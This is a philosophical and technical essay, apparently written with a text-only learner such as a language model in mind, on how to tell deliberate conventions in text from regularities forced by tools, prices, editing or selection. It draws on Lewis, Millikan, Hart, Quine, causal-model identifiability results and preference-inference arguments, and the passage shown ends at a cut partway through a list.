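# Deliberate Conventions and Process-Imposed Regularities: What a Text-Only Learner Can Tell Apart

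## How does a convention differ from a regularity that the production process forces?

Ernest Vincent Wright's novel *Gadsby* (1939) does not contain the letter E, apart from a few strays in printed copies. Wright explains in his introduction that he purposely avoided every word with an E in it, and also tied down the E type-bar of his typewriter so that he could not print the letter by accident. Either measure alone could explain the missing letter. A reader without the introduction would soon notice that the letter was missing, but would have to guess whether the writer had avoided it or the machine had been unable to print it.

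Some regularities in written language are conventions, patterns that people keep up because others follow or expect them, and that could have been different. Others are process-imposed, meaning that something in the making of the text forced the pattern, whatever the writer would have chosen. The two can look identical on the page, so a text-only learner may learn a pattern perfectly without learning what maintains it. A text-only learner is a person or system whose only evidence is finished text, with no view of how anyone wrote, edited or selected it. A historian with a box of unsigned letters is nearly in that position, and so is a language model in the first stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of documents.

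*Gadsby* is unusual because Wright left an account of how he kept the letter E out of it. He began the book in longhand, with only his own resolve to stop him from using an E. On the typewriter, he tied down the E bar with string to guard against slips. The string alone could not have produced the book, because a typist who ignored the missing letter would have produced "th", "hous" and "walkd", whereas Wright insists that all his words are whole and correctly spelled. His rule was also stricter than the string. He excluded "Mr." and "Mrs.", which are printed without an E, because the words have an E when read aloud. He also complains that he could not use any number between six and thirty, although he could have typed 17 as digits with the E bar tied down.

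None of this makes Wright's rule a convention. Nobody else was avoiding the letter, and nobody expected him to. He says he took the project on because people kept telling him it was impossible. Choice and constraint led to the same result in *Gadsby*, but convention is narrower than choice because it involves other people.

### How a process shapes text

The production process is everything that stands between a writer's choice and the text a learner sees. Its effects come from several places:

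- Devices. Many early typewriters had no key for the numeral 1, so typists used a small letter l.
- Prices. Telegraph companies charged by the word, and senders left out "the" and "a".
- Software. A phone capitalises the first word of each sentence, whatever its owner typed.
- Other people's editing. A newspaper's copy desk strikes the comma before "and" from every list that reporters file.
- Selection. A filter that discards every web page with a swear word on it leaves a collection of polite pages, though no writer changed a word.

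These do not all force a pattern to the same degree. A typist whose machine lacks a 1 key cannot print a 1. A price leaves every option open to anyone willing to pay, and it shapes telegrams only because senders mind the expense, so calling a clipped telegram "forced" is a simplification that fits poor senders better than rich ones. Selection changes no individual text, so the pattern it produces exists only in the collection.

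Editing is harder to classify. The reporter has no say about the comma, but the copy desk does, and it may well be following its own convention. The missing comma is then process-imposed for reporters and conventional for editors, so it is always worth asking whose convention a pattern is supposed to be.

### Lewis and the available alternative

The standard analysis of convention comes from a 1969 book by the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) introduces it with a game. Two people want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants, and neither cares which. If both pick the same one, each gets a payoff of 1; otherwise, each gets 0. This is a coordination problem because there is more than one way to succeed and what each person ought to do depends on what the other does. For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring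 coordination problem, and it perpetuates itself because nobody has a reason to depart from it while the others conform.

The order of day and month in a date works the same way. A British reader takes 4/7 to mean the fourth of July, and an American takes it to mean the seventh of April. If the population is British letter writers and the regularity is putting the day first, Lewis's conditions apply as follows.

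1. Everyone puts the day first.
2. Everyone expects the others to put the day first.
3. Everyone's preferences over the possible combinations are roughly alike. People want readers to understand their dates, and beyond that they hardly care about the order.
4. Given that all the rest, or all but one, put the day first, everyone wants the whole population to do so. A lone writer who puts the month first is a nuisance to others and to himself.
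5. There is an alternative, putting the month first, that everyone would want the whole population to adopt if all the rest, or all but one, had adopted it. The alternative has to exclude the original, and it does, since nobody can write one date in both orders.

All five conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the analysis to allow for occasional exceptions.

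The fourth and fifth conditions are the main ones that separate conventions from forced patterns. A typist whose machine has no 1 key has no alternative to leaving the numeral out, so its absence from her pages cannot be a convention, however uniform it is. The sender of a telegram does have an alternative, since she could pay for the articles, but what other senders do has no bearing on whether she should. Leaving out "the" saves her the same money even if no one else in the country does it. Under the definition in Smit's *An alternative to the Lewisian view of conventions* (2016), following a conventional rule serves its purpose better the more other people follow it. This is true of date order but not of leaving articles out of telegrams to save money.

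Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause of Lewis's analysis, and a few of their objections matter for text. One concerns what the participants have to know. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society with a single language, whose members believe on religious grounds that no other language is possible. They could not meet Lewis's requirement that the alternative be common knowledge, yet their language looks as conventional as anyone's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge located the arbitrariness in the situation, because the practice arose by historical accident and its members could, with comparable effort, have learned an incompatible one that served about the same purpose. This seems right, and it means that writers themselves may be unable to say that their pattern had an alternative, so a learner might not find out even by interviewing them.

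Other critics, including Wayne Davis, deny that conventions always solve coordination problems. Fashion is full of conventions, even though most people do not much care how others dress. Many prose habits are probably more like dress than like date formats. For example, readers will understand a novelist about equally well whether or not she italicises her characters' thoughts.

### When copying is enough

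The American philosopher Ruth Millikan requires much less of a convention than Lewis does. In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts* (2021), she describes a conventional act as first of all a reproduction. If the earlier acts it derives from had been different in some respect, its form would have differed to match. The copying may be direct or may happen through instruction and training. She also requires that function alone does not dictate the form, so a different form would have served as well if it had spread through the culture in the same way. In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, she says of this second requirement that the pattern spreads partly because of the weight of precedent, and not because it does its job better than its rivals. Children learn from their parents to loosen a stuck jar lid in hot water, but they keep doing it because it works, so it is a skill and not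 a convention.

Millikan's account doesn't require mutual expectations, common knowledge, or even that most people conform. Matczak (2022), in *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law*, regards the fact that it doesn't need general compliance as its main advantage over Lewis's. People can follow a convention without noticing. Millikan's example is how far apart two people stand to talk. The distance varies between cultures, and people pick it up as a skill because a partner who finds it wrong will move.

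On Millikan's account, whether an act is conventional depends on its causal history, which its form does not reveal. She points out that even if wearing black to a funeral is conventional, Susan may wear black to one without following the convention, because she may have picked the dress by accident. Similarly, a raised hand may belong to the convention for voting or the one for asking to speak, depending on which earlier raised hands it was modeled on. A text-only learner has the same problem with a missing comma, because the text does not show why the comma is missing.

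Suppose such a learner copies a forced pattern. For example, someone who has seen figures only in old typescripts might type the letter l for the numeral 1 on a modern keyboard, even though it has a 1 key. His l looks the same on the page as the old typist's, but she had no 1 key, whatever earlier typists had done. He would type 1 if the typescripts had contained 1s. Because he is reproducing a precedent, and another form would have served at least as well, his usage has the marks of a convention on Millikan's account, even though the pattern he copied was not a convention.

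An indiscriminate copier therefore turns forced regularities into conventional ones wherever the form is arbitrary enough, and if others copy its output, the pattern may spread to people who never faced the constraint. In a sense, such a learner cannot be wrong about its own practice, since it does write this way and does so because the writers it copied did, but it can be quite wrong about those writers. If it concludes that typists of the 1920s preferred the letter l, or would have objected to a 1, it has mistaken a missing key for a preference. Millikan's weak standard suits the question of what the copier is now doing. Lewis's conditions are more useful for asking what the original writers were doing, because applying them requires finding out what alternatives those writers had.

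### Observers who see only behaviour

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a social rule from a habit that many people happen to share. Both are regularities of behaviour, but as Shapiro explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, they differ in how members of the group treat departures from the pattern. When a group has a rule, its members criticise those who deviate, regard that criticism as legitimate, and take the pattern as a standard for everyone. People who merely share a habit need not be aware that they have it. Hart called the attitude of accepting a rule the internal point of view. Accepting a rule in this sense does not require moral approval. A judge who applies the law only to collect a salary can still accept it.

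Hart contrasted this attitude with an "extreme" external point of view, that of an observer who ignores beliefs and attitudes. Such an observer records how often people comply and which sanctions tend to follow when they do not. Watching a church, he would learn that nearly all the men are bareheaded and that a man in a hat sometimes draws a frown, but not that the congregation thinks wearing a hat there is wrong.

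A text-only learner usually has less evidence than Hart's observer, who at least sees the man who keeps his hat on and the frown he gets. Editors often correct deviations before prose reaches its readers, and any reprimand stays in the margin of a draft. Unless someone has complained in print about a deviation, the learner sees only text that follows the convention.

Criticism of people who deviate from a pattern is good evidence of a rule, particularly when the critic appeals to correctness and not to cost, but a convention can exist without it. Millikan thinks that sanctions have no bearing on whether a pattern is conventional. Her example is wearing white for tennis, which is the convention in many circles even though nobody minds if a player ignores it. Margaret Gilbert holds the opposite view, that a convention essentially tells people what they ought to do. Lewis is somewhere in between.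 He argued that conventions tend to become norms, since anyone who breaks one goes against what others expect and prefer. People also criticise departures from patterns that are not conventional. For example, an office manager who scolds a clerk for a wordy telegram is thinking of the bill.

### Fitting a rule and following one

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, W. V. Quine (1970) drew a related distinction between rules that fit people's speech and rules that guide it. He imagines two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. The two are extensionally equivalent, meaning they pick out exactly the same infinite set of well-formed sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, but they all end up sounding alike.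 Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys because both describe it truly, but each guides only half of them. For Quine, guiding is a matter of cause and effect, and a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. The speech of native English speakers fits both grammars, but neither guides it, apart from some schoolwork.

A transcript of the boys' English would not show who went to which school. This is the same problem as with the missing E, except that in the boys' case both possible causes are rules.

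Quine also discusses a view, held by Noam Chomsky and his followers, that challenges his two-way division between merely fitting a rule and knowingly obeying it. On this view, native speakers are in a state between the two, because they have a grammar implicitly in mind and heed it without being able to articulate it. One of two extensionally equivalent grammars may therefore be right and the other wrong. Quine does not reject this outright, but asks what the evidence would be. Judgments about which sentences are well formed cannot show which grammar is right, because both grammars allow the same sentences. Asking the speakers doesn't help either. If one grammar divides a phrase ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC, a linguist who asks speakers which division is the real one is asking a question he does not yet understand himself. The evidence would have to come from further dispositions,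 such as a readiness to accept certain transformations of a sentence and not others.

On conventions, at least, the Chomskian side has the stronger argument about the middle state, in which people are guided by a rule they cannot state. People who keep the local conversational distance are guided by a rule, though most could not give the distance in centimetres. If guidance required a statable rule, it would exclude Burge's islanders and much of what any fluent writer does. Quine's demand for evidence still holds, because a claim that one cause rather than another lies behind a pattern is partly about what people would do in circumstances not on record, and it has to specify those circumstances. His example is solubility, which would be a useless notion if it meant the chance of dissolving anywhere rather than in water.

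### Two tests

For conventions and forced patterns there are two circumstances that matter, and each gives a test.

The release test is whether a pattern would survive if someone lifted the constraint and people's expectations stayed the same. The missing 1 would not last long, if at all, but day-first dates would survive because no device was forcing people to write them that way.

A convention would change if people came to expect something else of one another, even if the constraints on production stayed the same. A regularity forced by those constraints would not. The order of day and month in written dates is a convention by this test. The absence of the character 1 from text typed on a machine with no 1 key is a forced regularity, because typists could not type the character even if they all agreed to use it.

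Both questions are counterfactual, since they concern texts that in most cases nobody has written. Each changes one cause while leaving the other alone, which writers on causation call an intervention. Neither test depends on what writers say about their reasons. Smit describes a driver who believes he keeps to the left out of religious conviction, but who would switch to the right if the left no longer kept him clear of oncoming cars. The driver is wrong about his own reasons, so what he would do if the circumstances changed is a better guide than his explanation. The same caution applies when a writer explains her use of commas.

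The expectations behind a convention have to be expectations of conformity. Wright cared a good deal about what people thought, and might never have written *Gadsby* if they had thought it was easy, but that doesn't mean he was conforming to their expectations by writing it.

With a constraint and an expectation both present there are four simple possibilities.

| What keeps the pattern in place | Constraint lifted, expectations unchanged | Expectations changed, constraint unchanged |
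|---|---|---|
| The constraint alone | Pattern goes | Pattern stays |
| The convention alone | Pattern stays | Pattern goes |
| Either one, each being enough | Pattern stays | Pattern stays |
| Both together, neither being enough | Pattern goes | Pattern goes |

The newspaper comma can illustrate the third row. Suppose reporters leave it out because their colleagues do, and the copy desk would delete it anyway. Reporters would still omit the comma if the copy desk were dismissed. If they were persuaded to use it while the copy desk remained, it would appear in their drafts but not in the paper. The comma would return to print only if both causes were removed. Someone who tested each cause separately might conclude that neither mattered, or that something else was responsible, such as private habit or usefulness. The telegram could illustrate the fourth row, if senders drop "please" only when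 the word costs money and the recipient won't take offence.

In real cases, convention and the production process usually both contribute, to varying degrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 telegrams leave out the articles. If the charge per word is abolished, the number falls only to 60, because people have grown used to the style. If the charge is restored but everyone comes to expect full sentences, the number falls from 90 to 50. The pattern passes both tests, since it persists without the charge and changes with expectations, yet the charge was responsible for 30 of the original 90 telegrams. Passing both tests therefore shows that convention contributes to a regularity, but not that it is the only cause. This fits Lewis's own allowance for degrees of conventionality, and Cailin O'Connor's view, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nearly everything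 is conventional to at least a small extent.

A constraint can also narrow the options and leave people to choose among the rest by convention. Typists using a typewriter with no 1 key had to type something else, but the capital I would have worked roughly as well as the small l. The absence of 1s is therefore forced, while the use of l in their place may be partly conventional, even though the same keystroke produces both patterns. Whether a pattern counts as forced can depend on how finely one describes it.

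A pattern can begin under a constraint and outlast it. A family that has sent one another telegrams for years may go on writing clipped sentences in letters, where extra words cost nothing, because that has become how the family writes, and a cousin who sends full paragraphs will seem stiff. By the release test, the clipped style of the first telegrams would have disappeared if the constraint had been lifted, but in the letters the constraint is gone and the style remains. Whether the style was forced or conventional therefore has no single answer for the family's correspondence as a whole. The change from one cause to the other may also be gradual. People come to expect what they keep seeing, so while both causes operate, the constraint is still creating the expectation, which makes it hard in practice to remove the constraint while holding the expectation fixed.

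A convention can also become a regularity that the production process forces. An editor's preference about capitals becomes a rule in a style sheet, then a setting in the software, and writers who use the software can no longer choose otherwise. Wright did something similar when he tied down the E type bar of his typewriter with string, so that he could not break his own rule against using the letter.

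## When do both explanations predict exactly the same text?

A text-only learner has to answer the release test and the test of changed expectations from documents that people wrote while every original cause was in place. Sometimes even unlimited text would not be enough, because a world where a convention maintains the pattern would produce the same documents, in the same proportions, as a world where a constraint forces it. Two causal accounts that predict the same observed data are called observationally equivalent. The mathematics of causal models shows when two accounts are equivalent and what kind of extra information would distinguish them.

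### Structural causal models

The standard tool is the structural causal model, which lists some variables and gives a rule for how each one gets its value. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give it four parts:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model
- the variables that the model explains
- a function for each explained variable, which computes its value from background variables and other explained variables
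- a probability distribution over the background variables.

All the chance in the model comes from the background. Once the background variables have their values, the functions fix everything else.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the background unchanged. This differs from selecting the cases in which X happened to equal x. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented drug. Among patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if officials gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they withheld it from everyone, 40% would, so the drug does harm on average. It looks effective in the records because doctors mainly give it to patients with a certain symptom, and in this example only people with a natural resistance to the disease have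 that symptom.

A causal quantity is identifiable if all models that satisfy the assumptions and yield the same data give the same value for it. To show that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two such models that give different values.

### A limit of 79 characters

Such a pair is easy to invent. For each document in a collection, let T = 1 if no line is longer than 79 characters, a limit taken from a real programming style rule. Let N = 1 if the writer follows a norm of keeping lines that short, and C = 1 if the writing software has a hard limit at the same length. N and C each equal 1 in half the documents, independently, and the learner sees neither. In model A, only the norm affects whether lines stay that short, so T = N. In model B, only the software limit does, so T = C.

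Model A is slightly artificial, since a working limit would shorten lines with or without a norm. The limit in model A makes most sense as a setting that writers have learned to bypass.

Both models give P(T = 1) = 0.5. Any particular sequence of short-lined and long-lined documents is exactly as probable under A as under B, so a larger sample makes the estimate of 0.5 more precise but does not help distinguish the models. Their predictions differ if the limit is removed. Under do(C = 0), model A still gives P(T = 1) = 0.5, because the norm remains, while model B gives 0. This is the release test from the previous section written as a formula, and a learner who sees only T cannot carry it out.

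Mixtures of the two causes also fit the same data. Suppose either cause is enough, so T = 1 whenever N = 1 or C = 1, and each occurs independently in about 29% of documents. Then about half of the documents (0.71 × 0.71) have neither cause, and P(T = 1) is again 0.5.

| | Model A: norm only | Model B: limit only | Mixture: either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lined documents observed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
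| After do(C = 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| After do(C = 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| After do(N = 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| After do(N = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Depending on how common each cause is in the mixture, the answer to do(C = 0) can be anything between 0 and 0.5. It should not be above 0.5, at least if removing a limit never makes anyone's lines shorter. Reading the documents therefore doesn't help the learner narrow down what share of the short-lined ones would stay short-lined, which could be anywhere from none to all.

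A learner who could also see N and C could usually tell the two models apart. In a quarter of the documents, the norm is present and the limit is absent. Model A makes all of these documents short-lined and model B makes none of them so, which means that seeing one would be enough to identify the model.

That remedy fails if the two causes always occur together. Suppose every publisher with the norm has also installed the limit, and no other publisher has installed it. Half the documents in the complete records then have N, C and T all equal to 1, and the other half have all three equal to 0. Models A and B both predict these records exactly, although they still disagree about do(C = 0). No document has one cause without the other, so the effects of the two causes can't be compared.

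### What the causal hierarchy theorem proves

Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result about the gap between data and causal conclusions. They build on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three layers, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. For the line-length collection they might be:

1. How common are short-lined documents?
2. How common would they be if no software had a limit?
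3. This document has short lines and its writer's software had the limit. Would its lines have been short without it?

A fully specified structural causal model is enough to answer all three kinds of question. An investigator normally has only the data that the unknown true model generates, and so needs to know whether the answers at one layer determine the answers at the next. If every model that matches the true one at a lower layer also matches it at a higher layer, the higher layer "collapses" to the lower. If the second layer collapsed to the first, correlations alone would be enough to answer every question about interventions.

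According to the causal hierarchy theorem, no layer collapses for almost every structural causal model. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, like the single point 0.5 on the line from 0 to 1. If someone drew a model at random from all those with a given set of observable variables, using any smooth probability distribution, the chance of drawing one with a collapse would be zero.

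Exceptions exist between the second and third layers. For example, let X be the result of a fair coin flip and let Y copy X. An experimenter who sets X finds that Y follows every time, which determines what Y would have been in each individual case. There are no exceptions between the first and second layers, because for every model there is another that generates the same observations and responds differently to some intervention.

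The proof of this last claim constructs the rival. If any of the observed variables depend on one another, a single hidden variable that sets all of them can reproduce the whole pattern, with no observed variable affecting any other. For example, someone who finds that short lines go with a certain brand of software can always suppose that employers choose the software and separately train their staff to write short lines. If the observed variables are all independent, the rival is a model in which one does affect another, but background variables happen to hide the effect. In an example that Bareinboim and colleagues adapt from Pearl, treatment and recovery are unrelated in the data, and half the patients recover. The treatment does nothing in one model of these data, but in another, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to three quarters.

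The theorem does not rule out causal inference from observation, and Bareinboim and colleagues state explicitly that it is not a general impossibility result. It concerns whole layers, so it guarantees only that there is some question about interventions that observational data cannot answer. It also concerns an investigator who has only data. With some prior knowledge of which variables affect which, observational data can settle many causal questions, and the second half of their chapter covers methods for doing this. A text-only learner has to get that knowledge from something other than the frequency of the pattern.

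Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, give examples of assumptions under which observations alone determine the entire causal model. One set requires that there are no hidden common causes, that all effects are linear and that the random noise is not normally distributed. Such assumptions seem hard to justify for norms and software limits, most of which are either present or absent.

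Ibeling and Icard also prove a topological version of the theorem for the step from experiments to counterfactuals. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of statistical tests keeps the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed bound and, when it is true, becomes certain to accept it as data accumulate. This standard is lenient, and they also let the learner see a result from every conceivable experiment at each step. Even so, no learner could verify that it was in a case where experiments settle all counterfactuals, because such cases form a meager set, which contains no open region, and the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open ones. So no assumption that would license arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from observations and experiments can itself be statistically verified. They don't need topology for the step from observations to interventions, because their second proposition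 confirms that observations never settle the effects of all interventions.

The gap between experiments and counterfactuals matters for claims about individual documents. Suppose software only warns writers about long lines, and an experimenter turns the warning on or off at random for each writer. In both groups, half the documents have short lines. Perhaps half the writers always keep their lines short, the rest never do, and the warning affects nobody. Or perhaps half write short lines only when the warning is on, and the other half only when it is off, so the warning determines line length in every document. The experiment gives the same result either way. The two tests in the previous section concern the pattern as a whole and belong to the second layer. The claim "This author kept her lines short because of the software" belongs to the third layer and needs more evidence than even a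 good experiment provides.

### Markov equivalence

So far the rival models have differed mainly in which hidden cause produces the text. Causal graphs show a different ambiguity. In these graphs, an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects, and the arrangement of arrows affects which patterns the data can show. In C → N → T, the software's limit (C) leads people to adopt the norm (N), and the norm keeps the lines of text (T) short. Once an observer knows whether a writer follows the norm, learning about the software does not help predict line length, so C and T are conditionally independent given N.

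Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences among the observed variables. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved around 1990 that two graphs over the same variables, without loops or hidden common causes, are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same colliders. A collider here is a variable, such as T in N → T ← C, with arrows from two causes that have no arrow between them. Colliders matter because they affect which variables are independent. For example, if either a norm or a limit can produce short lines, and the two are otherwise unrelated, then among short-lined documents the absence of a limit makes the norm more likely.

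The chain C → N → T and the fork C ← N → T connect the same pairs of variables and have no collider, so they are equivalent. In the fork, the norm came first, and people who followed it kept their lines short and installed software with a limit. Data on all three variables cannot show whether the limit caused the norm or the reverse without further assumptions or knowledge of which came first.

In the graph N → C → T, the norm leads people to install the limit, and the limit keeps the lines short. This graph is not equivalent to either of the other two, because it has an edge between C and T, which they lack, and no edge between N and T. Suppose, with invented numbers, that N and C match in 900 of 1,000 documents and that T matches its direct cause in 90% of cases. Fifty documents should then have the norm without the limit. About 45 of them will be short-lined if the norm acts directly on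 line length, but only about 5 if it acts only through the limit. A reader with access to N and C could easily see the difference.

The chain and the fork can still predict different effects of an intervention. With the same numbers, if nobody had ever had the limit, 18% of documents would be short-lined under the chain, because the norm would mostly not have arisen, and 50% would still be short-lined under the fork. But the release test in the previous section removes the limit while holding expectations fixed, so the norm stays. In that case, 90% of documents are short-lined under both graphs, compared with only 10% under N → C → T. The two Markov-equivalent graphs therefore differ on where the pattern came from, but in both a norm now maintains it.

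The evidence that separates N → C → T from the others disappears if the learner cannot see N and C, because with only T recorded, there is no independence to test. It also disappears if N and C always coincide, because the 50 documents in which they differ would not exist and both causes would predict line length equally well. A text-only learner's main problem is therefore that the causes are hidden or perfectly correlated. Strict Markov equivalence covers only part of this problem, mostly the question of which cause gave rise to the other.

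### Does the simpler explanation win?

When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Simplicity can't decide between the hypotheses in the 79-character example, because T = N and T = C have the same form, and swapping the letters turns one into the other. A person might still favor the limit because it takes a line of code, while a norm takes a community of people who expect things of each other. That judgment is about how the world works rather than the length of a hypothesis, and someone who knew that most software has no such limit could reasonably favor the norm.

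Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine a related problem in which the candidate explanations do differ in length. They ask whether an observer can infer what a person wants from their behaviour when the person is irrational in ways the observer does not know in advance. They divide the person into a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and limitations. The resulting behaviour is a policy π, so p(R) = π. In this report's terms, R is roughly what a writer would choose, and p includes whatever affects how that choice becomes text.

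Without further assumptions, the policy puts no restriction on R. For any reward function at all there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour from it, if only the one that ignores its input and always outputs π. The usual cure for this kind of problem is a preference for simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. They identify three degenerate explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be. Applied to a typist who keeps her lines short, they are:

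- She wants nothing, and her planner turns out short lines whatever her preferences.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and does it.
- She wants to do anything other than what she does, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

Any complete explanation can generate the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three degenerate explanations consists of the policy plus a few extra instructions, so all three are among the simplest available. Every explanation, including the sensible one, also has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and the planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged.

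The result depends on several assumptions. The observer knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in every situation in the environment. The programming language has to be "reasonable", meaning that it needs only a little code to express operations such as flipping a sign. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could have a one-symbol name. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture. They point out that the sensible explanation would have to specify the size of each bias, that judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple recipe despite long efforts.

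The conjecture is the weakest part of the case. These points suggest that a sensible explanation is complex, but the conjecture depends on whether it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. A person's behaviour may well result from her goals and her flawed way of pursuing them. If the shortest program generates the behaviour from those goals and flaws, each degenerate explanation has to contain that program and add something to it, which makes the sensible explanation slightly shorter. The argument also seems to prove too much. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with initial conditions that contain the entire history and laws that do nothing, but few people see this as a reason to abandon simplicity in physics.

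Physicists mainly want to predict what happens, and simplicity helps with that. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, an essay that discusses the result, distinguishes predicting people from working out their preferences in order to satisfy them. Someone who already knows the whole policy has nothing left to predict, so predictive success cannot favour one way of dividing it over another. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with physics, but an incomplete one, because physicists also want laws that describe what would have happened under other conditions.

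The objection does not help much with the sign-flipped twin either. The twin may need a few more symbols, and under a strict simplicity prior each extra bit halves its probability, so ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely. But changing the programming language can shift the lengths by more than ten bits, so such a small advantage may reflect the language more than the typist. Armstrong and Mindermann make a good case that simplicity does not reliably separate wants from limitations, and a weaker one that it favours the wrong answer.

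Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is also harder in one way than telling the norm from the limit. Removing a software limit and watching what writers do would distinguish models A and B. Their observer already knows the results of all such changes within the environment and still cannot tell a want from a limitation. Their result therefore does not show that nobody can tell a convention from a constraint.

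Their remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They think humans must share some of these, since people often agree about one another's motives. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour usually assume a particular model of how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews earlier results that rely on such a model. Once a model is assumed, combining behaviour from several environments can narrow down the reward, but the wrong model can lead to large errors.

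*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) goes further and claims that anyone who knows the planner and the policy can deduce the preferences. This does not hold in general, because a planner that ignores preferences produces the same policy whatever they are. Similarly, a learner who knows how a document was produced can often infer what its writer chose, but if a hard limit on line length was in force, the lines would have been short whatever the writer preferred.

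Philosophers also dispute what a preference for simplicity achieves in ordinary prediction. Daniel Herrmann argued that results in learning theory do not justify it, since equally efficient algorithms could favour the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that he left out essential features of these algorithms, but they defend them as a practical basis for learning, not as proof that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Even if they are right, learning well in this sense means predicting further cases of the same kind, and models A and B predict those equally well.

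### Certifying that the surviving models agree

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues address this problem in a September 2026 preprint, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They start from the fact that a learner does not need to find the one true model if all the models that still fit the evidence predict the same results for the interventions that matter.

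They first prove a limit on learning from observation. If two models fit the data but disagree about some share of the possible interventions, any learner's worst-case expected error is at least half that share. Models A and B, for example, give opposite answers about removing the limit for a short-lined document, so a learner who chooses either answer is wrong in one of the two worlds, and one who chooses at random is wrong half the time in both. Reading more documents does not lower this minimum error.

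Their method, Interventional Separation Selection, works as follows:

1. Collect all the candidate models that fit the observations.
2. Find an intervention, within a set limit on cost, about which two of the candidates disagree.
3. Carry it out on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within the cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

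If the true model was among the original candidates and the intervention results are accurate, every surviving model makes the same predictions as the true one for every permitted intervention within the cost limit. An investigator can check the stopping condition without knowing which model is true. If A and B were the only candidates, switching off the line-length limit for one short-lined document would be enough to tell them apart.

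Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, with two causes that always coincide. Each image contained three handwritten digits. The first digit indicated which of the other two to look at, and the correct label depended on whether that digit was 5 or more. In the observed images, large digits were always close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could get the right label from either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the experimenters edited a single digit, for instance by recolouring it, the networks disagreed with the shape-based label 26% of the time, because they had learned to read colour. That error fell to 3% when one digit in ten had a random colour during training, which gave the networks exceptions to the correlation.

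In the main test, the experimenters audited 18 networks on ten images each to find out what information each one used. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, while choosing edits at random required more than eight times as many. The candidates included the true description of the network for 96% of the images where this was possible. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs on those images, which the experimenters confirmed by trying every permitted edit.

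The guarantee fails when none of the candidates is correct, and it can fail without warning. Three of the networks had a hidden route around an internal component that every candidate relied on. When the experimenters allowed interventions on that component and set the highest cost limit, 97% of runs ended with a wrong certificate. The method only tries interventions for which the candidates predict different results, and here they all made the same wrong prediction. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the wrong certificates. By Khanzadeh and colleagues' formula, if the surviving models are wrong about 5% of the permitted interventions, about 60 random checks give a 95% chance of detecting the error.

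For text, the candidates might be a norm, a limit and a mixture of the two, when the real cause was an editor who rewrapped every line. A certificate that covered only those candidates could be worthless. The image experiment was also easier for the learner than text usually is, because both possible causes were visible in every picture. A text-only learner usually sees neither the norm nor the limit, and it cannot have a dead author write the document again with different software.

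Khanzadeh and colleagues describe one kind of evidence that requires no intervention, which is a verified fact about the circumstances behind a text. They show that, in a broad class of models, a hypothesis can fit any observed case by assuming suitable hidden circumstances. Model A explains a document with short lines by assuming that its writer followed the norm, and model B by assuming that the limit was on. Once a circumstance is verified, a hypothesis can no longer assume otherwise. If a purchase record shows that a document with short lines came from a machine whose software had no limit, model B is false, even though every line of the document fits its predictions.

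## When does the ambiguity change what a learner does in new settings?

A learner with no purchase record, or anything like it, still has to write the next document. Often it would write the same thing whichever explanation it believed. The ambiguity matters only when three conditions all hold:

1. The new setting lifts the constraint or changes the norm.
2. The two explanations then recommend different text.
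3. The difference costs someone something.

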